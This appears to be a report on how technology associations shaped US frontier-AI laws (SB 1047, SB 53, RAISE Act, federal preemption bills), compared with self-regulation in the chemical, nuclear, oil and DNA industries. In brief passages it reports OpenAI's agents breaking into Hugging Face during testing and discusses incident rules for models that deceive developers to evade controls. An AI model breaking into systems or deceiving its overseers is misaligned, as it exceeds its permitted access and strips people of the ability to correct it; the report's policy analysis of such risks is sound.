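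In early December the authority still appeared to be a plan. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders had just called for standards again. OpenAI was also supporting Appia, a separate project that aims to turn existing international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI systems (OpenAI, *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*).

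Audits may begin before the authority is operating. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Unless the authority launches very quickly, each company will choose its auditor before the authority can decide who is qualified.

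## Technology associations and the laws on frontier AI

The safety bodies that AI developers run or plan are voluntary, but three states have passed binding laws. Developers have lobbied on these laws directly and through technology associations. The associations helped defeat or soften several state bills, and they want Congress to replace state laws with a single national rule. By December 2026 Congress had not done so.

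### The associations and their members

TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Information Technology Industry Council represent many kinds of large technology firms. BSA represents makers of business software. Chamber of Progress calls itself a progressive technology association. Its corporate partners fund its work but don't vote on its positions.

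Membership lists change, but Google, Amazon and Meta have belonged to the first four. Microsoft is a long-standing member of BSA. OpenAI and Anthropic have joined some of these groups but have done much of their lobbying on AI safety themselves.

Most members of these technology associations buy AI or build products on it and will never train a frontier model. The American Chemistry Council's members, by contrast, run the plants that chemical laws regulate. None of the technology associations inspects its members' models, so they influence AI safety mainly through lobbying.

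### The California bill of 2024

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a weapon built using the model. The state could have sued developers that didn't comply.

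The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition against SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's frontier AI bill, that included TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. In August 2024, Wiener amended the bill to drop a proposed new regulator and limit the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. The Chamber still opposed it, writing in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill.

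The coalition made its fullest case in September, when California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Its main objection was that a developer might be held liable if someone else trained its published model further on weapons data and caused a disaster. The letter compared this to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car. It also objected that cloud companies would have to collect their customers' personal details, and that the bill's criteria, computing power and cost, would miss a cheap but dangerous model.

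The engine comparison is somewhat persuasive, because the maker of a general-purpose product can't foresee every use. But the letter overstated the bill's requirements. It warned of liability "regardless of culpability" but acknowledged that the bill required "reasonable care", which is much less than a guarantee against harm.

NetChoice and Chamber of Progress signed a separate letter, reproduced in R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), which argued that the law should regulate misuse instead of the development of models. That would put the blame on the person who causes the harm, but it doesn't help when a model causes harm before anyone outside the company has used it. This happened two years later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own testing.

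The companies did not all agree with the associations:

- OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Office of Senator Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) answered that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision", and that the bill asked developers to carry out safety evaluations they had already promised.
- Anthropic asked for changes, obtained several of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.
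- Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly because it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The coalition had made the same point, but that does not show it changed his mind. Nancy Pelosi and other prominent Democrats also opposed the bill.

### What California passed in 2025

In its veto letter, the coalition had said its members would support a California measure modelled on the White House's voluntary commitments, possibly as early as the next year. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was a fair test of that offer. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the rules for cloud companies and the liability for critical harms. It required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. It also protected employees who reported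 dangers.

The associations still did not support the bill. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists Chamber of Progress as opposed, and TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce as opposed unless the bill was amended. Some groups may not have had time to react to the latest changes, according to the analysis. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had joined a comparable federal or European scheme.

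The analysis also lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". The most important were:

| | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue above which the full rules apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
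| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |

The associations were not the only opponents, so they may not have caused all of these changes. Under the smaller penalty, even a company that only just reaches the revenue threshold would pay at most 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue for a violation.

Legislators also narrowed some categories of reportable incident, so that a developer has to report the theft or loss of control of a model under those categories only if somebody is killed or injured. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Under this wording, OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. The state could therefore fail to learn of some of the near misses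 that would be most useful to study.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law was an advance on voluntary promises because it made it illegal for a developer to publish a safety framework and then ignore it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After lobbying by the technology industry, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill much closer to SB 53, and she signed it that December. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the signed law while asking for a federal one.

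Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. California had dropped audits as a concession less than a year earlier, which only delayed their arrival in state law.

| Bill | Main duties | Outside audits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
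| California SB 1047 | Safety plan, shutdown ability, reasonable care | Every year from 2026 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published framework, model reports, incident reports | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published framework, incident reports | None | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to the other two laws | Every year from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

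### How strong the associations' arguments are

The associations' oldest argument is that state rules will conflict. A developer trains one model and releases it everywhere, so the strictest state in effect makes the rules for the whole country, including for people who can't vote there. Each new law also brings its own definitions, forms and deadlines, which are a nuisance with three states but could be a serious expense with 30.

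The laws conflict only in small ways so far. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by a conservative think tank, finds that all three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California generally allows 15 days to report an incident and New York allows 72 hours, so a developer can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. If one state required what another forbade, that would be a much better reason to override state law.

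The argument about small firms was more persuasive in 2024 than it is now. No ordinary start-up spends $100 million training a model, but many build on models that larger companies publish. If liability had discouraged those companies from publishing, start-ups would have lost access. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* (Chamber of Progress, 2024) added that the reporting duties would favour the largest firms. The laws that passed don't make developers liable in this way, and they answer most of the objection by reserving their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

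The associations' most durable argument is that nobody knows how to measure the risks well enough to write rules about them. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, wrote with the Consumer Technology Association that SB 1047 relied on standards for measuring frontier risk that did not exist. House Science Committee Democrats agreed in a letter on the bill, calling AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge".

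This was still partly true two years later. By then OpenAI itself was proposing outside audits in its blueprint for a federal law, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that the blueprint's evaluations and audits relied on methods that did not yet exist.

Immature standards are a good reason not to write detailed technical tests into a statute. They are a weaker reason to reject duties to publish a plan, report incidents or protect whistleblowers, since none of these requires a reliable test. The argument also partly works against developers, who cannot show that a model is safe to release if nobody can measure how dangerous it is. Finishing the standards could take a long time, and a law might speed up the work by giving companies a reason to fund it.

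### The campaign to override state laws

Federal pre-emption, in which a national law cancels or blocks state laws on the same subject, would give the associations the single rule they have asked for since 2024. In its letter requesting a veto that year, the coalition argued that the federal government was already acting, citing President Biden's executive order and the new federal AI Safety Institute. President Trump revoked the order four months later. The Maryland Tech Council's case against a state law on DNA screening had the same weakness of relying on federal action that could be reversed.

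In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block most state AI laws for ten years without putting a federal safety standard in their place. NetChoice and other associations backed the idea. Anthropic's chief executive publicly opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot repeal them.

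Supporters of preempting state laws then offered federal rules in exchange. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have blocked state laws on the development of frontier models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists training requirements, evaluation standards and release conditions among the state rules the act would have blocked.

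The federal draft was a much fairer bargain than the moratorium. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that many of the draft's duties closely followed the state laws, and the draft also required audits by federally licensed organisations. Developers would still have had to publish frameworks and report incidents, but for three years, a long time in AI, states could not have gone further.

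Members of both parties opposed the bargain. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which still aimed for uniform national standards. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were meanwhile drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

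That month, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and several AI safety groups made the opposing case in a letter to senators, published by ARI (2026), one of its members. The coalition asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. It warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

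Anthropic has supported state laws on frontier AI but also wants Congress to limit them. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The bill would pre-empt some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Independent evaluators would check developers, who could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the findings.

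Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the draft contained "sensible policies" that the company had advocated openly since June. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they already are. The main difficulty is the word "imminent", because a model that could help someone build a biological weapon might be very dangerous long before anyone could show that an attack was close.

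### Election spending groups

Some of the AI industry's political money goes to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. The best known, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. An early target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored the RAISE Act. On the other side, Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation.

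These groups differ from trade associations in that they represent no member companies and write no industry codes. An association's letter on a bill also sets out arguments that others can answer, while a super PAC's advertisements need not mention AI. But the two can reinforce each other, because a legislator who reads an association's objections may also be thinking about the next election. Hashim and colleagues report that AI money in the 2028 campaign is likely to far exceed what groups spent on the 2026 midterms.

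### The auditor deadline and the bills of December 2026

While Congress argued, the White House relied on promises. The accord that six companies signed in September covered internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, but it set no dates. In early December the companies agreed a timetable with the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan lists the deadlines:

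- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the commitments, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will write the internal standards themselves, up to a month after hiring the auditors. An auditor could therefore find that a company had fully complied with its own weak rules, as could happen under Responsible Care's certification.

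Three bills in Congress would go much further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider two of them, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, the strongest yet.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
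| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Binding federal safety standards | Government approval before each release | Evaluations, without binding federal standards |
| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions, and would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. Celeste Maloy of Utah, a Republican sponsor, wants to let states write their own safeguards. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider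 its biggest problem.

Their account of the bills mentions no response from the technology associations. The associations will probably object to the SAFE AI Act's liability rules and to the survival of state laws under all three bills, since liability and conflicting state rules were two of their main complaints about SB 1047. They will have time to make their case, because any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

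## What separates the cases that advanced safety from those that deflected it

The technology associations have fought most of the state bills on frontier AI, while the American Chemistry Council has spent three years asking Congress to restart security inspections of its members' plants. But the council has also opposed rules on safer processes for more than twenty years, so associations can't be sorted into responsible and irresponsible ones. The table compares what industry bodies did in each case, and its last column rates how well the outcome and the industry's part in it are known.

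| Case | Code | Who checked | Penalty | Lobbying aim | Incident response | Measured outcome | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Over 100 management practices | Members, then outside auditors from 2005 | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | In Canada, fewer new powers over toxic substances | Stronger codes after Bhopal | No cut in pollution, probably fewer accidents up to 2001 | Good on pollution, fair on accidents |
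| Chemical security and accident rules | Security Code of 2002 | Local outsiders, who confirmed physical improvements | Same as Responsible Care | For security inspections, against safer-process duties | CHEMTREC hotline | None | Weak |
| Chemical weapons treaty | The treaty's own rules | International inspectors | Trade limits on countries outside it | For ratification | – | Senate approved it | Fair |
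| Biological weapons protocol | None | Nobody | None | Against visits without an accusation | – | US rejected it | Weak |
| DNA synthesis | Screening of orders and customers | The consortium, at entry only | None published | Several firms for a screening law | Disputed one test, helped fix a flaw found in another | 12 of 13 members shipped disguised 1918 flu DNA | One disputed test |
| AUVSI | 12 general promises | Nobody | None | Open airspace, then limits on Chinese drones | Task force after Gatwick | None | Weak |
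| Drone hobbyists | Model-flying safety code | Nobody, for owners outside the club | Discipline for members only | Keep hobbyists exempt | Disputed the count of near misses | About a third of recreational drones broadcast their identity | Fair on compliance, weak on its causes |
| Nuclear operators | INPO's standards of best practice | Peer inspectors | Costlier insurance, lost accreditation | None by INPO | New inspections after Davis-Besse | Far fewer emergency shutdowns | Fair |
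| Offshore oil | Safety management systems | Accredited auditors | Little for staying out | Against compulsory systems, before the 2010 spill | New safety centre | None | Weak |
| Frontier Model Forum | Advisory guidance | Nobody | None | Precisely defined reporting duties | No public role in the Hugging Face case | None | Weak |
| Technology associations | None on model safety | Nobody | None | Against state AI bills, for one national rule | – | Weaker state bills | Good on the changes, weak on their causes |

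### How much eleven cases can show

Five factors might explain the differences: a credible threat of regulation, a shared reputation, outside checks with consequences, visible failures, and the separation of safety work from lobbying. Eleven cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one factor, because five factors that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and three of the cases involve the same chemical association. The nuclear operators are the clearest success, but they had all five, so it is impossible to tell from their case which ones mattered. Changes within one industry, such as those that followed the chemical association's decision to bring in auditors, are often more informative.

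The cases are also mostly American, and they come from events that left records. Disasters lead to public inquiries, and contested bills leave letters and drafts. A code that prevented accidents would leave much less evidence, as would an association that persuaded a legislator not to introduce a bill. Only the chemical industry has good data on outcomes.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, reviewed seven American security regimes, including those for chemical plants, the electric grid and payment cards. The researchers found that compliance suffered when a regime had weak leadership, requirements, verification or enforcement. They could not tell which regimes made companies most secure, because companies' security performance was mostly not public.

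*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), an Oxford paper, draws four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, using incident statistics, case histories and expert assessments. It concludes that voluntary initiatives can serve an important function in governing frontier AI because they use companies' own expertise and resources. However, it examines two industries where consortia had been "key to improving safety outcomes". This is a sensible way to learn how good consortia work, but it can't show what they have that bad ones lack. For example, the offshore oil centre also draws on its industry's expertise.

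Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, a 2021 project for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, included less successful efforts. Loke began with 20 leads, spent an hour or two reviewing each, and examined six that resembled AI development. The most successful were a campaign by physicists in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear research from Germany, and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for combining DNA from different organisms. Loke found that such efforts were more likely to occur under these conditions:

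- people could see that the risk was real
- the government looked ready to step in
- the field was small
- respected scientists supported the effort
- so did gatekeepers, such as journals or large customers

Loke cautions that six cases, many from biology, can't show how much each factor matters. The cases are also a limited guide to trade associations, because scientists led both of the most successful efforts, and a scientist who delays publication doesn't lose sales to a competitor.

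### A credible threat of regulation

A threat of regulation gives an industry a reason to adopt a code, and economists have worked out how strong that code should be. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that because getting a law passed takes the public time and money, an industry can clean up just enough that the further benefit of a law no longer justifies a campaign.

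Suppose an industry's pollution will do $100 million of harm to residents over the next few years, and a law would reduce this to $40 million. If the residents campaign for the law, they always succeed. The industry can adopt a code first, and it chooses the weakest one that will prevent the campaign.

| Cost of campaigning | What residents lose without a code | What residents lose with the code |
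|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $70 million (40 in harm, 30 on the campaign) | $69 million |
| $50 million | $90 million (40 in harm, 50 on the campaign) | $89 million |
| $70 million | $100 million, as a campaign isn't worthwhile | $100 million, as the industry needs no code |

In the top row, the code reduces the harm to $69 million. A law would reduce it by only another $29 million, which is less than the campaign for it would cost. The residents therefore don't campaign, and they end up $1 million better off than if they had. The industry avoids paying for the rest of the clean-up. As campaigning gets more expensive, the threat of a law weakens and the industry adopts a weaker code.

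Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea with data on toxic emissions. They measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups, and found that firms cut their emissions when membership grew. This is good evidence that firms respond to political pressure as well as to existing laws.

Forestalling a law looks better under the economists' model than it would under a safety test. The code in the top row leaves $69 million of harm when a law would have left $40 million, so it displaced a stronger safeguard. The residents are better off only because they save the cost of the campaign. They also have to know how much harm the code leaves. If they believe it has reduced the harm to $69 million when the true figure is $95 million, they won't campaign and will be $25 million worse off than if the industry had done nothing.

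Peach Bottom best fits the threat explanation, because INPO's criticism had little effect until the government closed the plant. The electric grid has a similar history. Mitch and colleagues recount that utilities set up voluntary reliability standards after a 1965 blackout left more than 30 million people without power, and that Congress made the standards compulsory after another huge blackout in 2003.

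The technology associations are the worst fit for the idea that outside threats lead an industry to adopt safety rules. When California's SB 1047 needed only the governor's signature, they asked him to veto it and wrote no safety code. The companies in the example would do the same if defeating the campaign cost less than the code, so a threat may lead an industry to lobby instead.

Companies may also ignore a code after adopting it. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines American plants that had promised the government they would police their own compliance with air pollution law. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them closely and if they had made it without an explicit threat of penalties. Those with poor records were less likely to keep it. A threat may therefore be enough to get a code written, but regular inspection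 does more to make firms follow it.

### Shared reputation

Nuclear operators fit this explanation best, since fear of each other's accidents led them to accept inspection by rivals' staff. Reddy, who writes a blog about AI and insurance, explains that the Price-Anderson Act also requires every reactor owner to contribute if a major accident costs more than private insurance covers. But Congress created that shared liability in 1975, and operators did not set up INPO until after the Three Mile Island accident four years later, so shared liability alone was evidently not enough.

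Pollution under Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, is the result that least fits the idea that a shared bad reputation leads an industry to improve safety. The industry's reputation was terrible and its members had strong reasons to repair it together, but they polluted no less than similar firms outside the programme. Investors nevertheless stopped marking down the whole industry's shares after each accident.

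Nash describes a study of 16 mid-sized firms in 1995. Almost all the firms had done more to involve employees in community relations, and many interviewees thought this was the whole purpose of the code. Changes inside the plants varied much more. Some firms called Responsible Care a new way of thinking, while others had only written down what they already did. A shared reputation gives firms a reason to improve what outsiders think of them, but cutting pollution is only one way to do that, and often an expensive one.

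### Outside checking with consequences

INPO is again the best fit, because a bad inspection can raise a plant's insurance bill. The chemical distributors' association also fits well. Nash reports that it ended three companies' memberships in 1995 for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer, and later expelled nine others over on-site audits.

The distributors' association was stricter than the chemical manufacturers' own association because its members had demanding customers and suppliers to satisfy. Responsible Care told manufacturers to check the distributors they used, and some manufacturers dropped those that fell short. Loke found something similar in DNA synthesis, where large drug companies pressed their suppliers to screen orders. Dropping a distributor also avoids much of the antitrust problem, because a manufacturer can normally make that decision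 by itself.

It is not known whether the distributors' code made anyone safer. In 2002 Nash was still calling for studies comparing distributors under the code with similar ones outside it.

The reduction in accidents under Responsible Care fits this explanation worst. It is the code's best-supported success, but it came while members mostly assessed themselves, before outside audits began. The most likely reason is that preventing accidents often saves companies money, so they need less outside pressure to do it.

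That would make checking most valuable where a safeguard costs a firm more than it saves, as with much pollution. Responsible Care's auditors failed to reduce pollution, but they judged management systems rather than emissions, so their failure doesn't refute this.

Andrew King co-wrote the first large study of the code's effect on emissions. He later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from government or campaigners, judge compliance impartially (often through third parties), and provide a forum for changing the rules. INPO's new inspections after Davis-Besse are one such change.

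A code can also reduce government oversight. Toffel and Short, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that plants which promised to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators then scrutinised them less. Both effects appeared only at plants with clean records, so regulators seem to have eased scrutiny where it was less needed. By contrast, members of Responsible Care had fewer planned safety inspections even though, in the raw data, their plants had more serious accidents. Regulators would do better to judge a firm by its own record than by its membership.

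### How visible failures are

Responsible Care fits this explanation best, since it appears to have reduced accidents, which make the news, but not pollution, which mostly doesn't. The comparison is useful because both results come from the same code in the same industry. It is still weak support, because companies also save money by preventing accidents, and that would produce the same pattern.

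DNA synthesis fits this pattern least well. No known attack has used DNA from a commercial supplier, yet the leading companies were screening orders before the government issued any guidance. The anthrax attacks of 2001 and a reporter's smallpox order had already made the danger easy to imagine, so the companies did not need a disaster in their own industry to act. Loke likewise found that efforts to govern nanotechnology failed where the risks were less obvious.

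Undetected failures may do more damage after an industry code exists. A supplier that ships a dangerous DNA sequence to the wrong customer will probably never find out, so it has no reason to improve its screening. Someone has to test the screening deliberately, as Kevin Esvelt's team did.

Governments can make failures more visible. American factories had to publish their toxic emissions, which allowed King and Lenox to show that Responsible Care was not reducing them. King says a federal report credited this research with a direct role in improving the programme. The association then brought in auditors, who did not measurably reduce pollution, but without the emissions data it could have kept presenting the programme as a success.

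### Separating safety work from lobbying

The nuclear and oil industries are a natural comparison because both set up a safety body after a disaster, but only the oil industry put its body inside a lobbying association. The nuclear industry's body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), best fits the explanation that keeping safety work separate from lobbying advances safety. However, the comparison overstates the value of separation, because oil companies can also stay out of their safety body with few consequences.

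CHEMTREC, a useful emergency hotline, is the case that least fits the pattern of safety work going better when it is separate from lobbying, because a lobbying association has run it for more than fifty years. Separation probably matters little for a service like this, which doesn't judge members. It matters much more when a safety body has to tell a member that its plant is dangerous, because that member may also help fund the association's lobbying and choose its leaders.

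Separation from lobbying groups also doesn't give a body authority over its members. The Frontier Model Forum is independent of the technology associations that oppose state AI laws, but it can't make its members do anything.

### Why one association supports a law and weakens another

An association can support one safety law while resisting another, and none of the five explanations accounts for this. A better explanation is how much each law would cost members compared with their competitors. The chemical association backed a weapons treaty whose inspections would cost members far less than the trade they stood to lose without it. Several DNA companies want a screening law because they already pay for screening and some of their rivals don't.

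Lyon, an economist who helped develop the forestalling model, describes two opposite strategies in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article in the policy magazine *Regulation*. An industry can act together to prevent a law, as chemical firms hoped to do with Responsible Care, or one firm can act alone to encourage a law that will cost its competitors more.

Lyon gives the example of DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, which are refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Its patents had long expired and its profit margins were low. When stronger evidence of the damage appeared in 1988, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs by 1999. The promise signalled to governments that substitutes were feasible, and in 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000. DuPont was ahead in developing the substitutes, so it gained more than anyone else. The ban was also very good for the ozone layer, so a company's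 selfish motive for supporting a safeguard is a poor reason to reject it.

Voluntary action can therefore prevent a law or help bring one about, and the share of the industry that takes part seems to matter. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. All three groups became less keen on strict regulation when they learned about fairly modest voluntary programmes, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. In an earlier version from 2017, the effect appeared only when nearly all companies had joined.

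These experiments measured opinions, not votes on real bills, but the results match several of the cases. The chemical industry's Security Code covered only a small share of hazardous sites, and many DNA suppliers never joined the consortium. Neither code could plausibly replace a law. In both industries, firms that followed the code came to want a law that would bind the rest. INPO covers every commercial nuclear plant, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now plans fewer inspections, partly because of the industry's strong safety culture.

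A code that covers a whole industry solves the free-rider problem, but is also the most likely to persuade a government to do less. Doing less may be reasonable if the code is as demanding as INPO's, but would be dangerous if the code were more like AUVSI's 12 promises.

An association also has to keep its members together, so it tends to favour laws that cost all of them little. The law on security inspections was one such law for the American Chemistry Council, because its members already had a security code. A duty to adopt safer processes would have let officials question how members designed their plants, and some members would have had to rebuild theirs.
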